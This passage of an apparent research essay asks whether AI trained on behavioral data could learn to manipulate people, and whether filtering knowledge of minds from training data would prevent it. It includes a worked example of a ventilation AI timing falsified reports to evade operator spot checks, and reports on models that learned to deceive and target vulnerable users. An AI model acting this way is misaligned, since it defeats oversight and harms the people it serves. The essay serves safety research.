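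Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected in 2003 that a rule about behavior, such as avoiding any food that a dominant animal has faced, would produce the same result. The objection is logical and applies to many other experiments. To infer that a rival sees the food, a chimpanzee must first notice which way the rival is facing. A chimpanzee that predicts the rival's behavior directly from that direction will make the same choices as one that also infers that the rival sees the food. More experiments of the same design can't distinguish the two, just as more records of workers and notices couldn't show whether the notices had any effect.

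They suggested an experiment to get around this problem. A chimpanzee tries on two visors of different colors that look equally opaque from outside, but it can see through only one of them. It then meets two people, one wearing each visor. It has never observed how anyone behaves in either visor, so it has no behavior rule to apply. If it treats the two people differently, it must be drawing on its own experience of seeing.

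Later experiments tested whether apes understand false beliefs. In 2008 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues found that chimpanzees distinguished between a competitor who knew where food was and one who didn't, but not between an ignorant competitor and a mistaken one. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues got a different result in 2016 by tracking apes' eyes. The apes watched films in which a person saw an object being hidden, then left, and the object was moved while the person was away. When the person returned, the apes tended to look toward where the person would wrongly expect to find it.

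A behavior rule can explain this too. As Moore and colleagues say of the similar test for children, a participant may pass by expecting people to look for an object where they last saw it. Cecilia Heyes proposed an even simpler explanation, that colors and movements in the films drew the apes' attention. Krupenye and colleagues answered Heyes by replacing the people with moving shapes, and the apes no longer looked in the expected place.

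In 2019 Kano and colleagues ran a test similar to the visor test. Some apes first encountered a barrier that blocked their view, and others encountered one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through up close. All then watched the same film, in which a person stood behind such a barrier while an object moved. Only the apes whose own barrier had blocked their view expected the person to be mistaken. Because both groups saw identical behavior, a rule about visible behavior alone can't explain the difference.

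The dispute isn't quite over. The philosopher Robert Lurz has argued that an animal in such tests might learn which barriers interrupt a line of sight and apply its old behavior rule to that, without any notion of seeing. Attempts to repeat similar eye-tracking tests with young children have also had mixed results. But the barrier experiment narrowed the question in a way that is useful for AI too. Behavior rules and an understanding of beliefs lead to the same actions in familiar conditions, but to different actions when something new determines what another individual knows.

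### The kind of regularity a manipulator needs

The dog relies on a rate that connects a signal with a response. Tables of time spent indoors record no signals, so they contain no such rates to exploit. A domain-restricted AI could learn more useful rates from its work, even from data on subjects unrelated to psychology.

Suppose a system runs a building's ventilation, reports the air quality every day, and has records of which reports the operator checked against an independent meter. The operator checks one report in five at first, but only one in fifty after a month without errors. If the system falsified ten reports at the start, its chance of escaping detection would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it waited a month, the chance would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. It could find this strategy without representing trust, boredom or any other state of the operator's mind. Under Ward and colleagues'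 definition, it would be deceiving the operator if it falsified the reports to stop the operator from intervening.

Its predictions would also fail easily in new situations. If residents complained of headaches, an operator who had seen a month of clean reports might start checking every one. Anyone who understood that the operator had relaxed because of a belief about the system would expect the complaints to change that belief. The table of checking rates has no data on complaints, so a system that had only the table would keep predicting one check in fifty.

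## Steering choices with models learned from behavior alone

A table of checking rates is short enough that anyone could find the safest moment to cheat. Larger records of behavior contain far more patterns than a person could find by reading them, but one network can learn those patterns and a second can search for ways to exploit them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built such pairs and tested them on 660 people in three simple tasks.

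### Practice on a simulated person

Their method has three steps.

1. Researchers record people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They train a small network, the learner model, to predict each person's next choice from what that person has seen, done and won so far.
2. They freeze the learner model and train another network, the adversary, against it. The adversary decides what the simulated person sees or wins next, and it scores whenever the simulated person makes the choice the researchers are aiming for. It can practice hundreds of thousands of times without involving anyone.
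3. The adversary sets the conditions for real people. In the closed-loop version, the learner model follows each person's actual choices and gives the adversary a running summary of them. In the open-loop version, the adversary gets no information about the person.

The learner models were tiny (the researchers considered networks of 3 to 10 units). The models received no text, personal details or information about what anyone believed or wanted.

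In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and learned after each choice whether they had won a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, and it was designed to make people prefer one square, the target. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on data from 484 people and tested the closed-loop adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time.

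The adversary did this mostly through timing. It assigned rewards to the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square. Suppose it placed all 25 of each square's rewards on trials where the person had a 90% chance of choosing the target. The person would find about 22.5 rewards on the target and 2.5 on the other square. In one simulation, the learner model tended to return to the target after trying the other square and winning nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after the model had left it.

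These tricks depended on human data. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each option from its rewards. With that adversary, the algorithm chose the target 73.4% of the time, but the learner model trained on human data chose it only 58.1% of the time. With the adversary developed for people, the algorithm chose the target 55.2% of the time.

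In the second task, the adversary needed no information about the individual. On each of 350 trials, people were supposed to press the space bar if they saw a common shape but not if they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared. After training on data from 770 people, it scheduled the shapes for 139 new people without receiving any of their responses. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. People make more errors late in a session, so the adversary moved rare shapes toward the end, but it also kept them spread out, because a cluster would have made people more careful.

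The third task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which chose how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 232 people whose partner repaid random amounts. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random partner had.

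Another adversary in the same game aimed for equal earnings. For example, when someone invested 10 units, returning about a third of the resulting 30 would leave both sides with 20. The adversary narrowed the gap in earnings, which shows that the same learner model can be used for a benign aim or a selfish one.

All three are simple tasks with small stakes, and two extra errors in 350 trials is a modest effect. The adversaries also did worse with people than in simulation (70% versus 76.4% for the squares). Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of people may have differed. They also warn that an adversary can push the learner model into situations missing from its training data, where its predictions may be poor.

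The training data came from experiments, so they contain more than "behavior alone" suggests. The experimenters controlled the rewards, the order of the shapes and the repayments, and in the last two tasks they varied them at random. The records therefore show how people respond to the same things the adversary later controlled. This is interventional knowledge, so the causal hierarchy theorem was no obstacle. Records of the same people's daily activities would not have been enough to train these adversaries.

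### Intuition against engineering

The task with two squares comes from a contest announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). The contest was meant to find out whether quantitative models of choice can influence people more efficiently than qualitative psychological principles. Research teams submitted reward schedules, again with 25 rewards for each option over 100 choices. Static entries fixed the whole sequence in advance, while dynamic entries could react to each choice. The organizers recruited 3,521 people to test the schedules.

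The most effective entry, an algorithm called RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), came from psychological intuition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes how it worked. Someone who kept choosing the target won in an easy-to-follow pattern, on every second click, then on every third, fourth and fifth. Trying the other option interrupted the pattern. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the idea came from informal tests in which colleagues kept saying they had figured out the logic. The 262 people assigned to RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time.

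Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved almost exactly the same rate. Nobody has compared the two on the same participants, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that a system could make up for a lack of psychological insight with records from a few hundred people. The contest is weaker evidence about the two approaches in general, because some designers also carried out their approach better than others.

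The RaCaS team's best static schedule reached about 64%, not significantly different from the winner of that track. It gave early rewards to the target and hid the other option's rewards at moments when people had just won and were unlikely to switch. Everyone assigned to that schedule got the same sequence, so it used no information about the individual. Relative to an even split, it shifted choices by about 14 points, while reacting to each person's choices shifted them by about 20. The two designs also differed in other ways, so the six-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of live feedback.

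Participants won fewer rewards because they were attracted to the pattern. With RaCaS they won about 25 on average, the same as they would have won by clicking at random. Those who divided their choices roughly evenly won 28, while the others won 24.6. Each reward was worth a cent, so the loss was trivial, but the participants were trying to win as much as possible and the algorithm got many of them to act against that aim.

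### Records of cooks and of reviewers

The adversary's training data came from experiments, but ordinary records can sometimes serve the same purpose. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used recorded games of *Overcooked*, in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The researchers changed the scoring so that, for instance, a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it. The recorded players had never tried to get their partners to make the deliveries.

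The system learned to influence its partner by combining pieces of different games. A player in one game might change plans and leave a plate on the counter, while a player in another might see a plate nearby and pick it up. The training method estimates how much reward tends to follow each action in each situation, and passes those estimates back from later situations to earlier ones. Putting a plate near the partner then gets a high estimate, because partners who see a nearby plate tend to deliver soup. Hong and colleagues report that systems trained this way steered people toward better play on new tasks. A version that also estimated the partner's current strategy could learn to change it, for example by blocking the onions until the partner switched to tomatoes.

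A cooking game has far fewer hidden causes than the workplaces with warning notices, where strict managers could have explained the whole difference. Nearly everything a player reacts to is on the screen and therefore in the record, so it is reasonable to assume that the record omits nothing important, though that assumption would rarely be reasonable for a survey of daily life.

In an experiment closer to the ventilation engineer's situation, people made decisions with an AI's advice. For *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin gave people tasks such as judging from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI made a recommendation and showed how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had contributed to it. Li and Yin recorded 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people per task and trained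 a network to predict whether a person would accept the advice. The network predicted this correctly 65% to 79% of the time.

They then gradually adjusted the explanations until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The recommendations stayed the same, and each altered explanation still had to support its recommendation on balance. In one test, they tried to make people judge that men had high incomes and women had low ones. In another, they tried to make people predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't. New participants who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions than those who saw ordinary ones, and they generally didn't notice anything wrong. Explanations altered for a benign purpose improved people's decisions in most of the tasks.

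The smallest of these training sets had 630 decisions from 42 people. An engineering firm could easily collect that many records of which design reports its reviewers approved and what each report emphasized. Li and Yin's network had no history of the person it was influencing, so a system trained on the firm's records wouldn't need past decisions from the reviewers it later dealt with.

### Centaur and the argument over cognition

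Each learner model so far covered one task, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced a model that covers many, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into text to create Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, and trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, to predict those choices. The training adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original ones. It scored the model only on its predictions of participants' responses, so the model learned to predict behavior rather than to complete the text of the instructions.

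Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each prediction by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, specialized cognitive models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58, which correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56% for the person's actual choice. Centaur outperformed the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also outperformed them when a familiar task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, and it outperformed Llama on logic problems, which Binz and colleagues had left out of the training data.

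They called Centaur a foundation model of human cognition, meaning a general model that others can adapt to many purposes. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) accepts the main point, that Centaur transfers regularities in behavior from one task to another. Other researchers doubt that it is a model of cognition at all.

One is that Centaur may make little use of the task instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it had done best, with the instructions either removed or replaced by an instruction to always choose J. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four. With everything removed except the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* likewise attributes much of its advantage to patterns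 in the order of people's choices. But Centaur predicted choices better with the full text in Liu and Ding's tests, so its predictions depend partly on the task.

Another reason is that good predictions don't guarantee realistic behavior. Someone might pick the left-hand option 50 times and then, when it stops giving rewards, pick the right-hand one 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the program made its own choices, it would never switch. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found a milder form of this problem in Centaur. Centaur predicted choices well in a task where the better option changed halfway through, but when it played by itself it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. The choices it had predicted came from a simple learning algorithm,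 not from people, which makes that comparison less direct.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, with better results. In a task that tests how people explore unfamiliar options, it scored about as well as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues ran the same task and found that Centaur did not explore more when it had more choices left, which is the effect the task was designed to detect. Both results could be right, because the two teams measured different things.

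Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object to the whole idea in *Not Even Wrong*, arguing that Centaur is on the way to a model of behavior "sans cognition". A theory of memory should rule some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Given the data, Centaur could learn to predict a creature with such memories as readily as it learned to predict people. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted an artificial agent's responses poorly (35% correct, compared with 64% for people), but they were testing what it had already learned, and the objection is about what it could learn. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that even a perfect imitation of human behavior might explain nothing.

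Much of this dispute matters little to developers who worry about manipulation. A shortcut based on the order of choices is still a regularity that an adversary can exploit, and Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary exploited several such regularities. Centaur's trouble playing on its own matters more, because an adversary practices against a simulated person, who has to react realistically over a whole session. An adversary that practiced on the runs in which Centaur never switched its choice would learn the wrong tactics. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to find the experimental designs with the largest effects, which is similar to what an adversary does, but their own tests didn't include steering anyone.

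Like the AI persuaders, Centaur started from a model trained on human writing. Dezfouli and colleagues' tiny networks, though much less capable, are therefore better evidence about a system that has only behavioral data.

### Defaults, letters and reminders

Governments and companies have influenced large groups for decades without simulating anyone. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a study of American retirement plans by Madrian and Shea, in which participation among new hires rose from 49% to 86% once enrollment became automatic. An employer can use that result knowing only that people tend to stay with the default. The paper also cites letters that reduced households' electricity use by about 2% by comparing it with their neighbors'. The sender needed only each household's meter reading, not any information about what the people living there thought.

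Reminders have smaller effects than defaults, but they are cheap enough to send to everyone. In 2022, Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported a trial in which nearly 690,000 Walmart pharmacy customers received either one of 22 text reminders about flu vaccination or no message. The reminders raised the vaccination rate by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The most effective one told people twice that a vaccine was waiting for them. Neither experts nor laypeople had predicted that it would work best, so the trial provided practical knowledge that psychological expertise hadn't supplied.

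Published studies probably exaggerate how well such methods work in general. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average effect fell almost to zero after correction for journals' preference for positive results (a standardized effect of 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14). At that size, a randomly chosen person who got the intervention would score higher than one who didn't about 51% of the time. Also in 2022, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published academic trials with 126 trials by two American organizations that design such interventions for governments. The average gain was 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the others, which covered 23 million people.

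An average over so many kinds of intervention hides large differences between them, and a manipulator would not use an average one. A system with a table of trial results could choose the intervention with the largest reliable effect. It would have more trouble predicting the effect of an untested message, because the table wouldn't show why the best interventions had worked.

### Learning from users' reactions

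Developers can train a system that interacts with the public to maximize clicks, viewing time or approval. The system then learns which outputs work from people's reactions, without needing data from anyone else's trials. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to recognize and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

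An example with invented numbers shows why training can have this result. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and manipulation raises their approval rate from 50% to 100% but lowers everyone else's from 80% to 20%. Manipulating everyone would lower average approval by nearly 58 percentage points, while manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it by one point. Training for approval therefore rewards the system for using any cue in the conversation that tells the two groups apart. Such targeting is also hard to catch, because a tester who tried the system with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no vulnerable ones.

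Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, but a similar problem has occurred in a deployed product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. It had made other changes at the same time, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

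Competition for an audience can have the same effect. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose by 14%, although the models had instructions to stay truthful.

Recommender systems come closer to learning from behavior alone, because they can rank posts by how people reacted to earlier ones without modeling why they reacted that way. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with those users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favored angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. This is good evidence that a system trained on reactions can show people posts other than the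 ones they say they want. It is weaker evidence of manipulation, because the study didn't test whether the ranking changed anyone's behavior outside the site.

### The exposure data that come closest

The table sorts these cases by the data behind them. "Live feedback" means the system or schedule could react to the people it was influencing.

| Case | Sequences from individuals | Responses to interventions | Live feedback |
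|---|---|---|---|
| Squares and trust game (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rare shapes (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Yes, from other people | Yes | No |
| RaCaS | Informal tests only | Informal tests only | Yes |
| Cooking game (Hong and colleagues) | Yes | Only those that arose in ordinary play | Yes |
| Altered explanations (Li and Yin) | Separate decisions | Yes | No |
| Centaur (not used for steering) | Yes | Yes | No |
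| Defaults and reminders | No | Yes, as averages | No |
| Chatbots trained on approval | Conversations | Yes | Yes, during training |

Most of the successful cases relied on data about how people's choices respond to interventions, and several used no live feedback. The Exposure Factors Handbook's averages and epidemiologists' risk coefficients contain no such data.

CHAD's diaries contain sequences, and a network could learn from them what people usually do after dinner. But nobody assigned those people their circumstances, and the diaries, unlike the records of a cooking game, leave out most of what people were responding to. The composite histories in APEX are even less useful for this purpose, because they can't show how a person's experience on Monday changed their behavior on Tuesday.

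ABMHAP, the EPA's program of simulated people with needs, could replace a learner model. An adversary that practiced on it might discover that delaying an agent's sleep makes the agent skip breakfast before work. But it would discover only the reactions the programmers wrote, which might differ from those of real people.

Trials of behavior change come much closer. Their published averages are enough for choosing among messages already tested. The participant-level records behind those averages are nearly the same kind of data as Li and Yin's, and a system could train a learner model on them. For example, a trial of several prompts for replacing a ventilation filter might record each household's choices over a year.

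Logs from a building's control system can contain everything in the table. They record what the system did to the temperature, airflow and alarms, what the occupants did next, and how both changed over months. A rule about training data might not cover such logs, because the system would produce them during normal operation.

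## Training experiments that remove knowledge from a model

A rule that withholds psychology but allows behavioral data works only if a model can't rebuild the psychology from the behavior. Experiments on other topics give some idea of whether it could. Some researchers have filtered a topic out of a model's training data and measured how well the model still performed on that topic. Others have trained a model on indirect clues to a fact and checked whether it inferred the fact.

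### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models that know little about the biology of dangerous pathogens. They used an existing model to list technical terms from thousands of papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training data. A strict version of the filter removed all the others, while a milder version used a small classifier to check them and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

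They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |

The filtered model's 35.4% score may reflect test-taking tricks more than knowledge of biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

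The models' ignorance was fairly durable. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a small dataset) on 305 million tokens about the missing biology. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models that had learned the biology and then undergone a procedure to suppress it. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the suppression but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

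O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good text on hazardous biology, since the study's dataset and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. This obstacle would not protect a model trained without information about people, because text about people is free and plentiful.

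Filtering also failed to stop models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. A suppression method that scrambles a model's internal processing of such text prevented this, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with a helpful abstract. A ventilation system that uses a filtered model could likewise read an engineer's emails. But finding an answer in an abstract is mostly reading comprehension, while predicting from those emails how the engineer would react to a report might require the psychology that the filter removed.

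### Filtering single words

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving its knowledge of neighboring subjects such as biology. A classifier judged each token in context, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Training then ignored or hid the tokens classified as medical.

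On medical text, the largest token-filtered model (1.8 billion parameters) did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and the resulting model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse in subjects far from medicine.

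Token filtering could help developers who want to keep descriptions of behavior in the training data but remove descriptions of beliefs, because a single sentence often contains both. Suppose an occupational health report includes the sentence "38% of workers took off their respirators by noon because they believed the dust had settled." A token filter could keep the statistic and hide everything from "because" onward.

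Such a filter would have to be very accurate, though. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and deliberately adding even slightly more errors made the filter much less effective. Filtering more aggressively made up for a poor classifier but somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. They also point out that their classifier detects medical knowledge, which isn't quite the same as the text that makes a model good at medicine. For example, GPT-2, an earlier language model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

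Larger models may be better at learning from the text that filters miss. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which concerns filtering for quality, reports that sufficiently large models extract useful information from very noisy text. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, but their models were small by current standards. They warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that remain.

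Other methods keep the unwanted text in training and control how the model learns from it. Gradient routing tries to confine what a model learns from labeled text to one part of its network, which developers can then remove. *DETER* (2026) notes that SGTM, a related method, can outperform filtering when the labels are imperfect. DETER's own method trains the model on the unwanted text in a way intended to make later fine-tuning on that subject harder. The strictest restriction proposals would not allow any of these methods for knowledge of people, because the model would still train on text about people.

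### Inferring a hidden city

Even if a filter removes every explicit statement of a fact, a model may be able to infer the fact from the remaining data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues gave code names such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples that gave only the distance or direction between a code-named city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometers away. No example revealed a code-named city's real name.

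When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. They also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the other choices came from neighboring countries. The models couldn't see the training examples while answering and didn't write out their reasoning. Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them essentially failed.

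The clues in this task determine the answer. The distance from one known city places the hidden city on a circle. The distance from a second city usually narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance normally identifies the right one.

Another of their tasks is closer to population statistics. They fine-tuned models on individual tosses of coins that landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so a model had to combine many examples. The models were not very accurate when asked about a coin's bias, but the researchers could still identify the correct coin from the answers of 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. A model can therefore learn a rate from individual events even if the rate is not in its training data. Withholding a table of how often operators check reports would achieve little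 if the training data recorded the individual checks.

Treutlein and colleagues found these inferences unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, and thought that models at the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they gave to both, and current models are far more capable.

Later results are mixed. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) repeated the city task and a task about unnamed mathematical functions with Gemma 3 12B, an openly available model. Fine-tuning every layer produced almost no ability to identify the hidden city or function. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer worked well for a function and somewhat for a city. In the successful cases, fine-tuning mostly had the effect of adding one nearly constant vector to the model's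 internal activity. Wang and colleagues suggest that this vector points the model toward a concept it already has, so that "City 50337" becomes linked to the model's existing information about Paris.

### From behavior to beliefs

If that explanation is right, the city experiment is weak evidence that a model could rebuild psychology from behavior alone. GPT-3.5 had been trained on a great deal of text about Paris and only had to identify which city the clues described. A model trained on no text about minds would first have to form the concept of belief from people's behavior. But if the filter missed some of that text, the model might still have the concept, and behavioral data could then help the model apply it.

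Behavioral records also identify beliefs much less reliably than distances identify a city. As in the experiments with apes, a rule about behavior can often predict the same actions as an understanding of beliefs. But an understanding of beliefs would predict some records better. Suppose a diary study runs during a bus strike. On the first morning, people who haven't heard about the strike walk to the stop, wait and go home, while those who have heard stay in. A model that tracked who had heard could predict these mornings better than one that tracked only people's habits, so training a model to predict diaries might lead it to form something like a concept of knowledge.

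To rebuild a theory of mind, a model would need data showing what information reached whom. CHAD's diaries don't record what news people received, so a wasted trip to the bus stop would look much like a short errand. In a summary table, the trip would only add a few minutes to the average time outdoors. Rebuilding a theory of mind from either source therefore seems unlikely to me, though this is my inference and not an experimental result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved the more general question of whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter.

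### Why knowledge of people is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues' filter relies on the rare vocabulary of hazardous biology. If their list had included "think", "want" and "know", it would have flagged most ordinary prose. It would still have missed sentences like "She checked the drawer again", which suggests that she expected to find something there without using any psychological term. Even technical specifications reflect their writers' purposes. Kumar and Garrabrant raised this problem of implicit human models.

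A filter for such material would also have to miss very little. Suppose 40% of a training set of 550 billion tokens reveals something about how people think, and a filter catches 99% of it. The 2.2 billion tokens it fails to catch would be about seven times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore the missing biology knowledge.

Removing passages from the training data does little to remove knowledge from a model when many similar passages remain. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers deleted passages from a training set and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed some of the deleted passages word for word. Similarly, deleting one story about a mistaken belief would make little difference to a model trained on thousands of others.

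O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. In studies that filtered out toxic or harmful text, the models were sometimes easier to push into bad behavior. Knowledge of people includes both precise facts and general understanding. The size of a framing effect is a precise fact described in technical vocabulary, so developers could probably filter out Skladany's list of behavioral economics findings much as O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology. The general understanding that people can have false beliefs about where something is comes from stories, arguments and instructions of every kind, and the biology results give little reason to expect that a filter could remove it.

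### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that filters psychology or social text out of a model's training data and then measures theory of mind, persuasion or deception. The nearest evidence comes from studies that add such text or track models during training.

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on computer-generated stories about who knows what raised accuracy on a standard theory-of-mind test by 27 percentage points. But if developers removed those stories, a model might still acquire the same ability from other text.

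In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested models at many points during training. Their stories follow the puzzle about Sally's marble. In one, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance. The Olmo 2 models had trained on roughly ten times as much text, and the two larger ones (7 and 13 billion parameters) rose above chance late in their main training.

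Even those two models predicted false beliefs correctly only when the last sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the". When it began "David goes to get the wine from the", they did worse than chance, although later training improved the larger model. The larger model also tended to place the wine in the garage when the sentence was about what Marta thinks, even though Marta had moved it. Much of its success may therefore have been a response to the word "thinks". In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found this kind of bias in both people and language models, but people were more sensitive to what a character actually knew. A filter that lowered a model's score on such stories might have removed a response to particular words rather than an understanding of beliefs.

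Models trained only on scientific data don't fill the gap. Protein and genome models learn from sequences and can't read a story about David's wine, so their failure on it would be uninformative. A language model trained only on research papers could read the story, but its training data would include psychology papers. Filtering can also be reversible in some of these models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes work in which fine-tuning the genome model Evo 2 on virus genomes excluded from its training improved some of the abilities that the exclusion was meant to limit.

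### A direct test

Researchers could test population data directly by training several models on the same science and engineering text and adding different data to each. They would first filter the shared text to remove as much about minds as possible.

| Added data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Weather records | A baseline without behavioral data |
| Summary tables of people's activities | The effect of averages |
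| Diaries from single persons | The effect of individual sequences |
| Ordinary text about people | A check that the test can detect knowledge of minds |

If each of CHAD's 179,250 diary days takes up 500 tokens, the whole database is about 90 million tokens, less than 0.02% of what O'Brien and colleagues used. With so little data, the researchers would probably have to repeat the diaries and add them near the end of training, where they would have more influence. They would also have to train several copies of each model, because models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

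To measure how well the models predict beliefs, the researchers could use simple event records that show who was in which room, when an object moved and where each person went next. Written stories would be a poor choice because the filter would have removed much of their vocabulary. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman warn that a model might correctly predict that someone will look for a fork in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the starting and final locations would control for this. A model could also fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs, so the researchers should first check that it can report where the object is. The test should have separate questions about what people know and what they will do, as in SimpleToM, one of the tests used in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality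 are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026).

Small models might all score at chance, as Pythia did, which would hide any difference between them. The researchers could avoid this problem by fine-tuning each model on examples of false beliefs and counting how many it needed to reach, say, 75% accuracy. If a model had already learned something about beliefs from the diaries, it should need fewer examples than the model trained on weather.

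A test of influence could recruit adults who agree to receive possibly misleading reports and pay them for picking the better of two ventilation designs. Each model would promote an assigned design, the worse one half the time, by selecting five true statements from a fixed list. The fixed list would keep differences in writing ability from affecting the result. All the models would first learn from the same few hundred recorded choices, so the comparison would show whether the tables or diaries gave them an advantage. If people picked the worse design 30% of the time after reading the weather model's report and 40% after reading the diary model's, about 350 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise to only 35% would take about 1,400 per group.

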